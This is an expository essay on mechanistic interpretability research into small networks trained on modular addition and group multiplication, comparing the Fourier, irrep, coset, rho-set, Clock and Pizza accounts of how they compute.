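The post ends with a long list of further questions, an offer to advise anyone who works on them, and an advertisement for a research assistant. Nanda recommended the problem to newcomers because the network is tiny and everything runs in a notebook. He suggested starting with modular subtraction by training a transformer on it, predicting its algorithm, and using the same analysis to check the prediction.

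The exercise works well because the answer differs from the published one in a way that is easy to check. To subtract b, the hand on the dial turns backwards, and two signs change:

cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a − b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) − cos(wa)sin(wb)

For example, 50 − 80 is −30, or 83 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the cosine and sine are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80. The first formula gives 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × (−0.53) = −0.21, which is the cosine for 83. A student who transforms the weighted sums of neurons should therefore find that the two products in the cosine terms have coefficients with the same sign, whereas in the addition network the signs are opposite.

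Other items on the list are open-ended. One is to train a network on excluded loss, to see whether that speeds up grokking, prevents it, or steers the network towards particular frequencies. Another is to predict which neurons will form a cluster, and to alter the clusters by changing the starting weights. A third is to give one network separate outputs for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and see whether each has its own phase change. Nanda later wrote a much longer series for the forum, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. By the time of the AXRP interview, he was mentoring a project that extended the algorithm to other groups, although his own interests had mostly moved to language models.

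The group published its code and saved weights with the paper, so a student can skip the training and start with the analysis, as Balcells did. The paper has also been used in university teaching. Tim Kolber's slides for a January 2025 session at Heidelberg University pair it with the paper by Liu and colleagues on embeddings. Presenters were still explaining the group's paper to audiences in February 2026.

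For an October 2024 class linked to David Bau's interpretability lab, Sri Harsha and Nikhil wrote an introduction that covers the paper and two later studies of training. They repeat the paper's account of the three phases almost word for word and call the argument "air tight", which is more than Nanda claimed for it. They also mistakenly take the waves in a + b that appear in the weighted sums of neurons as evidence that the MLP layer does not compute the sum. Nanda and colleagues concluded that these waves appear because the MLP layer has computed them.

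## The same method applied to other groups

The project Nanda was mentoring on other groups led to a second paper, *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). *A Toy Model of Universality* argued that the waves and trigonometric identities are one case of an algorithm that works for any finite group. Two other teams then studied the same kind of network and disagreed with Chughtai, Chan and Nanda about how it works.

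### Groups and their matrices

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity, must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo 113 is a group whose elements are the 113 rotations of the dial. Its identity is the rotation by zero, and combining two rotations in either order gives the same result.

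The 120 ways of rearranging objects in five places form another group, S₅, and here the order in which two permutations are applied does matter. Suppose one permutation swaps the objects in places 1 and 2 and another swaps those in places 2 and 3. The object in place 1 ends up in place 3 if the swap of 1 and 2 comes first, but in place 2 if that swap comes second. By convention, ab means b first and then a.

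A representation gives each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For the rotation a at frequency k, the matrix has rows (cos(wa), −sin(wa)) and (sin(wa), cos(wa)). Multiplying the matrices for a and b reproduces the two identities behind the Fourier multiplication algorithm, with cos(w(a + b)) in the top left and sin(w(a + b)) below it. Each of the 56 frequencies gives a separate representation.

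A permutation of five objects can be written as a five-by-five matrix, with a 1 in row j of column i if it moves the object in place i to place j, and zeros elsewhere. Rearranging a list of five equal numbers doesn't change it, so part of this matrix has no effect. Removing that part leaves a four-by-four matrix, the "standard" representation. It can't be split into smaller parts, so mathematicians call it an irreducible representation, or irrep. S₅ has seven irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign irrep assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The others are standard, standard multiplied by sign, two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6.

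### Multiplying matrices and taking a trace

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings and multiplies them in its neurons to get ρ(ab). It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, which for most irreps of S₅ happens only when c = ab. The sign irrep can only separate even answers from odd ones. Sam Marks contributed the core idea, and Nanda completed it.

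For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the original algorithm. For the standard irrep, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus 1. The right answer matches ab on all five objects, so it scores 4. A candidate that matches on three objects scores 2, and one that matches on none scores −1.

The main example was a network trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of elements of S₅. It had a separate embedding for each input, 128 ReLU neurons and a matrix mapping the neurons to the logits, with no attention. It memorised its training pairs in about 2,000 epochs and generalised between epochs 87,000 and 120,000. Restricted and excluded loss showed the same three phases as in modular addition.

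The finished network used the sign and standard irreps. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this fit lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings had room for 120 independent directions but used 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrix. Seven neurons handled the sign irrep, 119 handled the standard irrep, and two never fired. Removing the standard ρ(ab) terms from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from random guessing. Removing the terms in ρ(a) or ρ(b) made no difference.

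For the sign irrep, one can follow the multiplication neuron by neuron. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) equals 2st. Chughtai and colleagues had no such account for the standard irrep, but expected the network to do something similar. They recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. But they had first projected the neurons' outputs onto the space spanned by the entries of those matrices, so the result had to be a combination of those entries. The match shows that the neurons' outputs contain all 16 entries, but not that the network multiplied two matrices to produce them.

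### Seven groups

They repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four seeds each, in this kind of network and in the earlier paper's transformer design. D₅₉ and D₆₁ consist of the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S₆ contains the permutations of six objects, and A₅ contains the even permutations of five objects. The table gives the average share of the variance in the neurons' outputs that ρ(ab) explains.

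| Group | Elements | Without attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ (addition mod 113) | 113 | 12.0% | 16.8% |
| C₁₁₈ (addition mod 118) | 118 | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| D₅₉ | 118 | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| D₆₁ | 122 | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| S₅ | 120 | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| S₆ | 720 | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| A₅ | 60 | 10.3% | 8.2% |

Most of the remaining variance comes from ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone. ReLU would produce shares about this small, even though the whole algorithm depends on this step. In a neuron that computes ReLU(cos(wa) + cos(wb)), the single waves account for about 74% of the variance, cos(w(a + b)) for 11%, and cos(w(a − b)), which is useless for addition, for another 11%. So the low shares aren't evidence against the algorithm. The network can do without the largest part of what its neurons compute, so a high share doesn't mean a term is important.

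The results are less clear-cut for the cyclic groups than for the others. Keeping only the predicted terms lowered the loss for S₅, S₆ and A₅, but raised the average loss from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.26 for transformers trained on C₁₁₈. One bad seed in four could produce such an average, but the increase doesn't fit the paper's summary that restricting a network to these terms doesn't affect its performance.

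### Weak and strong universality

The title refers to a hypothesis from *Zoom In* that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it holds, the results of reverse-engineering one small network should apply to others. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which the same circuits appear every time, from a weak form, in which networks share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily.

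They found evidence only for the weak form. All their networks seemed to use the algorithm, but the irreps varied between networks. Of 50 networks trained on S₅ with different seeds, most learned two irreps, usually sign and standard. Some learned other irreps or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional irrep. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than the simpler networks, although they have more parameters. The variation is consistent with the earlier modular addition results, where networks trained with other seeds used different frequencies from the mainline network's five.

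The researchers had wrongly expected networks to prefer low-dimensional irreps. Networks often learned five-dimensional ones. They also learned the standard irrep much more often than the standard irrep multiplied by sign, although the two have the same dimension and the second performs better for the same total weight. The researchers suggest that a "periodic table" of possible features may still exist for real tasks, even if no single network contains all of it.

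### Circuits built on cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up for S₅ and S₆ in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. In S₅, for example, the 24 permutations that don't move the object in place 1 form a subgroup. Following each of them with the same fixed permutation gives a coset. If the fixed permutation moves the object in place 1 to place 5, the coset contains all 24 permutations that move that object to place 5.

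A neuron can test whether ab moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The permutation b moves this object to some place k, and a moves the object in some place m to place 5, so ab passes the test exactly when m = k. The embedding of a adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on m, and the embedding of b adds the negative of the value for k. The two contributions cancel exactly when m = k.

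So if the neuron fires, ab doesn't move the object from place 1 to place 5, and the matrix to the logits lowers the scores of the 24 candidates that do. ReLU also gives zero when the sum is negative, so other neurons have to cover those cases. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they single out one permutation without the network needing to multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For each neuron, they searched all subgroups (156 in S₅ and 1,455 in S₆) for the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's inputs. In the vast majority of neurons, the inputs were almost exactly constant within each coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

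Nanda had told them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep. They also argued that the irrep account predicts neither these constant values nor the pattern in the output weights. Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights (an average correlation of 0.81), while neurons for different but equivalent subgroups, which often share an irrep, do not (−0.002).

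### Why the same evidence fits both

Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. The trace of the standard irrep counts the objects that ab and c move to the same place, and each of those objects corresponds to a coset that contains both ab and c. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same logits as one that multiplies matrices and takes a trace.

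The embeddings don't distinguish between the two accounts either. Because the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add to zero, a neuron's input from b is an exact combination of entries of the standard matrix for b. The standard irrep would explain 100% of the variance in such an embedding even if the network only used it to look up where b sends one object. Deleting the standard irrep would destroy the network's performance under both accounts.

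Chughtai and colleagues had plotted their embeddings in two dimensions and seen the permutations cluster into cosets of a subgroup with 12 elements. The plotting method involves randomness, and they couldn't say whether the clusters meant anything.

### What both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions of single neurons were correct, but that neither explained how the neurons work together. Their explanation uses what they call a ρ-set, which is a set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep permute. The smallest ρ-set for the standard irrep has five vectors, one for each place, arranged like the corners of a four-dimensional tetrahedron. The values a neuron receives, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, are the positions of the five corners along some direction. In about half of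 the networks, all the neurons for an irrep use the same direction.

This shared direction makes the circuit work. Apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate, the network gives c a penalty equal to the sum, over the five objects, of ReLU(v(m) − v(k)). Here v denotes the five values, k is the place to which b moves the object, and m is the place from which a would have to move it to agree with c. For the right answer, m = k for every object, so the penalty is zero. For any other candidate, the m's are the k's in a different order, so the five differences add up to zero without all being zero. At least one is therefore positive, and the candidate is penalised. With the values above, a candidate one swap away from the right answer gets a penalty between 2 and 8.

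The penalty depends only on how c differs from the right answer, so the right answer has the same lead for all 14,400 pairs. The argument also explains a result that Stander and colleagues had called very strange and counted as evidence for cosets. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the average loss fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel in the sum, so the change doubles the logits. This roughly squares a small loss, which would give 4 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the measured value.

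Wu and colleagues could also explain why some irreps are more popular than others. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set:

| Irrep of S₅ | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First of dimension 5 | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second of dimension 5 | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Dimension 6 | 6 | 20 | 400 |

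They report that this order matches how often the 50 earlier networks learned each irrep, though the three in the middle were close. Those networks had 128 neurons, which would explain why none learned the irrep of dimension 6. But that size can't be a strict limit, because some learned the irrep that needs 144 neurons.

### Interventions that confirm too much

Besides observing the network, Stander and colleagues changed it in some ways that should break a coset circuit and in others that should leave it intact. Every result matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so the networks can't be using a coset circuit of this kind. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes approximate cosets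 instead.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

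Every change had the same kind of effect in both. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their success is only weak evidence for it, because networks without cosets pass the same tests. The original work on modular addition has the same weakness in its ablations of waves in a + b.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

For a stricter test, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), whose lead author, Jason Gross, advised them. The method turns an explanation into a proof that the network gets at least a certain percentage of inputs right. As with the standard Yip and colleagues proposed, a good explanation should make the proof require less computation than running the network on every input. *Compact Proofs* tried this on small attention-only transformers that find the largest of several numbers.

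For S₅, a program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In this network, the correct answer's logit leads the next highest by the same amount for every pair, so a single run is enough to find that lead. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones on each pair. If the difference is smaller than the lead, the real network must be right on that pair. A wrong explanation makes the difference large, so it can't produce a false guarantee.

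They trained 100 networks on S₅. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. For most of the others, it guaranteed nothing. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network because it doesn't specify which values the neurons should give to each coset, so the program had to allow for the worst case.

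That bound of zero is weaker evidence against the coset account than it seems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned the account into a proof, and that a poor bound doesn't refute an explanation. But a high bound strongly supports one, so the method is a useful complement to interventions.

Their own explanation did not fit 45 of the 100 networks, because the neurons for an irrep did not share a direction or some of the pairs of vectors were missing. Yet the neurons in all 100 had both of the properties that the earlier papers described, so anyone checking only those properties would have wrongly thought they understood every network. On A₅, the explanation did not fit 78% of networks.

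The guarantees cover only accuracy, as the same approach gave no useful bound on the loss. The running time doesn't include the work of finding the explanation, and the step that sorts neurons into ρ-sets was fragile enough that the researchers ran it several times per network and kept the best result. Even so, this is the most convincing account of these networks so far, for the half that it covers. It hasn't replaced the others, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) still cites irreps and coset circuits as alternative readings.

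The proof method has spread more widely than the result. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could, in principle, build such a proof from a crosscoder, which breaks a network's activations into features shared across layers.

### Which irreps training selects

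Two theoretical papers have begun to explain why networks learn irreps. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues proved in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. He, Wang and colleagues proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irrep. They also proved that a neuron's output weights come to match the product of its two sets of input weights, a pattern that Wu and colleagues had observed. Their networks square each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU, and they train on the complete table, so there are no unseen pairs on which the networks could grok.

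For groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, He and colleagues showed that the irrep that is strongest in a neuron at the start is almost always the dominant one after training. This supports the lottery-ticket guess that Nanda favoured. But it also implies that the neurons spread evenly over all the irreps, whereas the mainline network ended up using only five of 56 frequencies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still don't know which irreps a network will use until they have trained it, and connects this to an open problem about training networks to be interpretable.

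## Networks that add in a different way

Researchers disagree about how networks do modular addition, as they do about permutation groups. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues described networks that had the familiar circular embeddings and got every sum right, but whose logits did not fit the Fourier multiplication algorithm, also called the Clock. They named the new procedure the Pizza. Later researchers have questioned whether the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms.

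Their networks add modulo 59. The two main examples, Models A and B, are one-layer transformers close in size to the mainline network, with vectors of 128 entries, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Model B has ordinary attention, while Model A has constant attention, which gives a and b the same weight on every sum. The neurons in Model A therefore receive little more than the sum of the two embeddings, and any multiplication has to happen after the embeddings are added.

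### The midpoint of two numbers

For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/59, so that the number a sits on the circle at (cos(wa), sin(wa)). The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of a and b:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The average is the midpoint between the two numbers, inside the circle. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends only on the difference between a and b. It lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, which depends only on their sum. All pairs whose sums have the same remainder share a line, and the 59 lines cut the disc into thin slices, like a pizza.

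To read off the answer, the network has to find the line through the centre that the midpoint lies on. The midpoint can be on either side of the centre, because cos(w(a − b)/2) may be negative, and the line's angle is half the one needed. Doubling the angle gives the right one, and it no longer matters which side the midpoint is on, because opposite directions have the same doubled angle.

ReLU neurons can do this because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value |x|, and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The two expressions agree at every multiple of 45 degrees. Halfway between, at 22.5 degrees, the first is 0.54 and the second 0.71. Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, this gives approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation with axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The last matrix then compares the result with each candidate c, as in the Clock.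 The scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

They differ only in the midpoint's distance from the centre. Zhong and colleagues prove that a factor like this is unavoidable, because any combination of the four single waves that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b.

They also traced the procedure through the weights of an even simpler network, which has two layers of ReLU neurons and no attention. For one of its circles, the procedure uses 44 neurons in the first layer. When a test point is at angle t on the circle, their combined contribution to one output direction is close to 8cos(2t + 2), so the neurons do double the angle. The second ReLU layer was unnecessary, as accuracy stayed at 100% without it.

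### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

If a and b lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. With 59 marks, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. At frequency 17, which Model A uses, 45 is at mark 57 and 19 is at mark 28, so they are 29 marks apart and their midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre.

The sum 6 + 58 has the same remainder, 5, but at frequency 17, 6 and 58 are next to each other. The table compares the two sums on Model A's three main circles, assuming the circles count equally.

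| | 45 + 19 | 6 + 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint's distance from centre, frequency 17 | 0.027 | 0.999 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.530 | 0.437 |
| Frequency 44 | 0.339 | 0.770 |
| Total score of the right answer | 0.896 | 2.206 |
| Total score of the best wrong answer | 0.822 | 1.559 |

With only the circle for frequency 17, the network could hardly distinguish between the candidate answers to 45 + 19. The other two circles arrange the numbers differently, so 45 and 19 are no longer opposite each other, and the correct answer gets the highest score. Its lead is only about 0.07, compared with 0.65 for 6 + 58. In the Clock, for a given set of frequencies, the lead is the same for every pair.

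Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting the embedding down to one or more of its circles. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. Model B got 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

Model A also compensates for the main circles' failures with extra circles. For each main circle, its embedding contains another at twice the frequency, which the paper calls an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency turns half a turn into a full turn, so numbers nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on the extra one. The extra circle adds −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score, where w is still the main circle's frequency. It helps most where the main circle fails, because the factor −cos(w(a − b)) is largest there. For 45 and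 19, that factor is 0.999. The extra circles mattered little in the finished Model A, whose accuracy was still 99.7% after Zhong and colleagues removed all three.

### Telling a Pizza from a Clock

Zhong and colleagues propose two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a candidate answer's score responds to a small change in the embedding of a with how it responds to a small change in the embedding of b. It is 100% if the two responses always point in the same direction. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

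Model A's result mostly follows from its constant attention, which adds the embeddings together before they reach the neurons. A change to either embedding therefore has nearly the same effect whatever the neurons do next. For Model B, the comparison is with the Clock's formula, which when differentiated gives a similarity of cos(w(a − b)). This averages to zero over all pairs, so Model B, at 33%, differs noticeably from a network that computes the formula exactly.

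The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the right answer's score. It groups the pairs by a − b and divides the average spread of scores within a group by the spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely fixes the score, as in the Pizza, and a value near 1 means that the difference hardly matters. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. (An exact Clock would give every right answer the same score, leaving no spread to compare, so for Clocks this measure depends on their imperfections.)

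The strongest evidence comes from the isolated circles. With only one circle left in Model A's embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3% of the variance in all 205,379 logits, while the Clock formula explained 75.4 to 75.6%. The two formulas overlap heavily, so the second figure doesn't mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock. If a network's logits follow either formula exactly, the other still explains 8/π² of the variance, or 81%. The comparison is therefore informative only when one formula fits almost perfectly and clearly better than the other.

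### Attention and width

To see what decides between the two, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention. Their attention rate α multiplies the learned attention, and 1 − α multiplies the constant kind. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 it has none that depends on the input. (Yip and colleagues state this the wrong way round in their background section, assigning rate 0 to the 2022 design. Their results are unaffected, because they describe their own networks as having constant attention.)

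Low attention rates produced Pizzas and high rates produced Clocks. Wider networks needed a higher rate to become Clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width favours the matrices and neurons over attention, because they handle longer vectors as the network grows, while an attention head still assigns only one number to each symbol. At width 1,024, after several tries, they got a Pizza with fully ordinary attention. Its distance irrelevance was 0.156 and its gradient symmetricity was 99.5%.

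*The Clock and the Pizza* describes "sharp" transitions in its introduction, but it also calls the change continuous and suggests that some networks are hybrids, with Clocks on some circles and Pizzas on others. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared.

These results cover only a minority of the trained networks. The main plots include only networks whose embeddings form near-perfect circles, which was true of 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the excluded networks placed the numbers along a line or on a looping three-dimensional curve, and the paper doesn't explain how those networks add.

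### Neurons as a numerical integral

Zhong and colleagues, like Nanda's group, relied mostly on running the MLP layer to establish what it produces. Yip and colleagues wanted to explain why a few hundred ReLU neurons double an angle. They studied networks with constant attention, again modulo 59, and found a regularity in the weights.

Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. If we ignore the midpoint's distance from the centre, the neuron's input is cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), where φ is a shift that differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron's weight to candidate c is close to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output shift is twice the input shift. The shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle.

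These facts are enough to produce the answer. After ReLU, a cosine wave of angle θ becomes a sum of waves:

ReLU(cos θ) = 0.32 + 0.5cos θ + 0.21cos 2θ − smaller terms

The term in cos 2θ contains the doubled angle that the network needs. As φ runs once round the circle, this term goes through two cycles, and so does the outgoing weight. When the matrix adds up the neurons, those two waves reinforce each other and the rest cancel. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum becomes an integral over φ from −π to π:

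∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(w(a + b − c))

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it only approximates the integral. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in a row that approximates the area under a curve. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled shifts and even spread in attention-free ReLU networks that add modulo 23. They describe the cancellation as a majority vote among noisy neurons.

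This account makes it possible to prove a limit on the error without running the network on any inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's error is limited by how far its neuron's shift lies from the stretch of curve it covers. Adding up these limits bounds the error for every pair. The bounds are loose, at roughly ten times the true error or more, but still informative. Yip and colleagues obtained similar bounds for other seeds. In 100 of their 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency coming in and going out. These networks had 358 single-frequency circuits, of which 295 had a true error below 10%, with a median bound of 40%.

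They proved that the main part of the MLP layer closely approximates the integral. This does not prove that the network adds correctly, because the bound ignores the neurons' weaker frequencies and the routes around the MLP layer. They leave a bound on the complete logits to future work.

### A Pizza with the logits of a Clock

The integral keeps the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the logits should follow the Pizza formula. But the Clock formula fits Yip and colleagues' main network better.

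They resolved this by splitting ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2. For the absolute-value part alone, the order is reversed, and the Pizza explains 99% of the variance while the Clock explains 85%. The x/2 part is linear, so it can't double an angle, but most of these neurons also receive a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which the x/2 part lets through. That wave adds a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), the same correction that an accompanying pizza provides.

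The two parts can complement each other well. The Pizza's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1 as the difference between a and b changes, but adding −0.42cos(w(a − b)) gives a factor that stays between 0.42 and 0.72. The right answer's lead then varies much less from pair to pair, and the logits look like those of a Clock, even though the attention layer did no multiplication.

This correction matters a lot here, which is a little odd because Model A hardly needed its accompanying circles. Weight decay may explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues set it to 2 and suspected that it had pruned those circles during training, whereas Yip's group set it to 0.01.

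### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

If constant attention can produce a Clock's logits, the two algorithms may be more similar than they seem. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of the same scheme.

The scheme is modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers with no common factors. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only candidate in both cosets.

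A prime such as 59 can't be split in this way, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the idea of a coset to an approximate coset, a run of neighbouring marks on one circle. For 45 + 19, the five numbers nearest the answer at frequency 17 are 50, 57, 5, 12 and 19. At frequency 3 they are 24, 44, 5, 25 and 45. Only the answer, 5, is in both lists. In a network, each neuron fires on such runs, and adding the scores from all the frequencies picks out the number the runs share.

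The paper also estimates how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds modulo n with m randomly chosen frequencies of equal strength. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9. Four random frequencies therefore give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time, and trained networks also use only a handful. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds only about two frequencies. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention.

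Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception and use all the available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or another layer changes this.

The number of frequencies is a real prediction, and it held up. The claim about approximate cosets is much weaker, because the definition allows a run of almost any length, and any neuron whose input is a wave fires on some run of neighbouring marks. The paper itself states that all sinusoidal functions satisfy its theorem, so a network built from waves would almost certainly fit the scheme.

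The group first expected networks to learn the exact version of the theorem when the modulus has factors. With modulus 66, networks did prefer frequencies that produce exact cosets, but they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't produce exact cosets. The group proposed the approximate version in response.

The assumption that neurons settle on single waves also needs evidence in each setting. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, constructed a case in which a network with one neuron does not settle on a single frequency. This doesn't contradict the observations in wide networks, but it shows that training does not always produce single waves.

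### The shape of what the neurons receive

McCracken's group still accepted that Clock and Pizza circuits could be "very different" in detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rejected even this in a follow-up paper at ICLR 2026. They studied all the neurons of one frequency together to find what shape their inputs form as a and b take every pair of values.

If attention had already added the angles, as Zhong and colleagues describe for the Clock, the neurons' inputs would lie on a circle with one point per remainder. If the neurons receive a plain sum of the two embeddings, their inputs fill a disc, like the Pizza's midpoints. The shape depends on the shifts of each neuron's waves in a and b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that equal shifts give the disc. Independent shifts give a torus, the surface of a ring, where a and b keep separate angles.

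They then examined trained networks that Zhong's group had released. In both the Pizza and the Clock, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation at the plotted frequency, and the points formed a disc. They also trained 703 networks of each kind. With ordinary or constant attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, as expected with equal shifts. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side rather than summed formed the torus.

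This is good evidence that attention does less of the multiplying in these Clocks than Zhong's description implies. The paper's stronger claim that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice" goes too far given its own appendices. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also receive a wave in a + b, so attention does some of the multiplying, an effect the authors call a weak non-linearity. Gradient symmetricity still separates the two populations strongly, though it does not separate every individual network. By that measure, both kinds of transformer are also far from networks that simply add their embeddings, although the main text calls them "nearly the same".

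In a shorter version of the work, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that because the shapes are equivalent, the representations are too. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the algorithms are the same, because two networks can start from the same disc and do different things with it.

### Is the 2022 network still a Clock?

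None of these papers reports Zhong's two measures for the mainline network, but in the original analysis the network's logits are those of a Clock. A single-frequency Pizza would have about 18% of its logit variance in waves that depend only on a or only on b, at twice the key frequency. Nanda and colleagues found no large components of that kind, only the 20 products that the Clock requires.

The mainline network's attention heads multiply waves only at frequencies 35 and 52. At 14, 41 and 42 they pass on a plain sum, as constant attention would, so the neurons receive much the same kind of input as those in a Pizza. If a Clock has to multiply in its attention layer, this network is a Clock at no more than two of its five frequencies.

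This does not overturn the 2022 result, because the algorithm that Nanda's group described specifies which products the network forms but does not require attention to form them. Zhong and colleagues added that requirement by making multiplication in attention part of the Clock's definition.

### Facts or levels of description?

Part of the dispute is factual. Researchers can measure whether the neurons receive an angle that attention has already added or two embeddings that still need combining. So far, they have mostly found the two embeddings, though attention's contribution varies between networks. Some networks also give the correct answer a much smaller lead than others do when the two inputs are nearly opposite.

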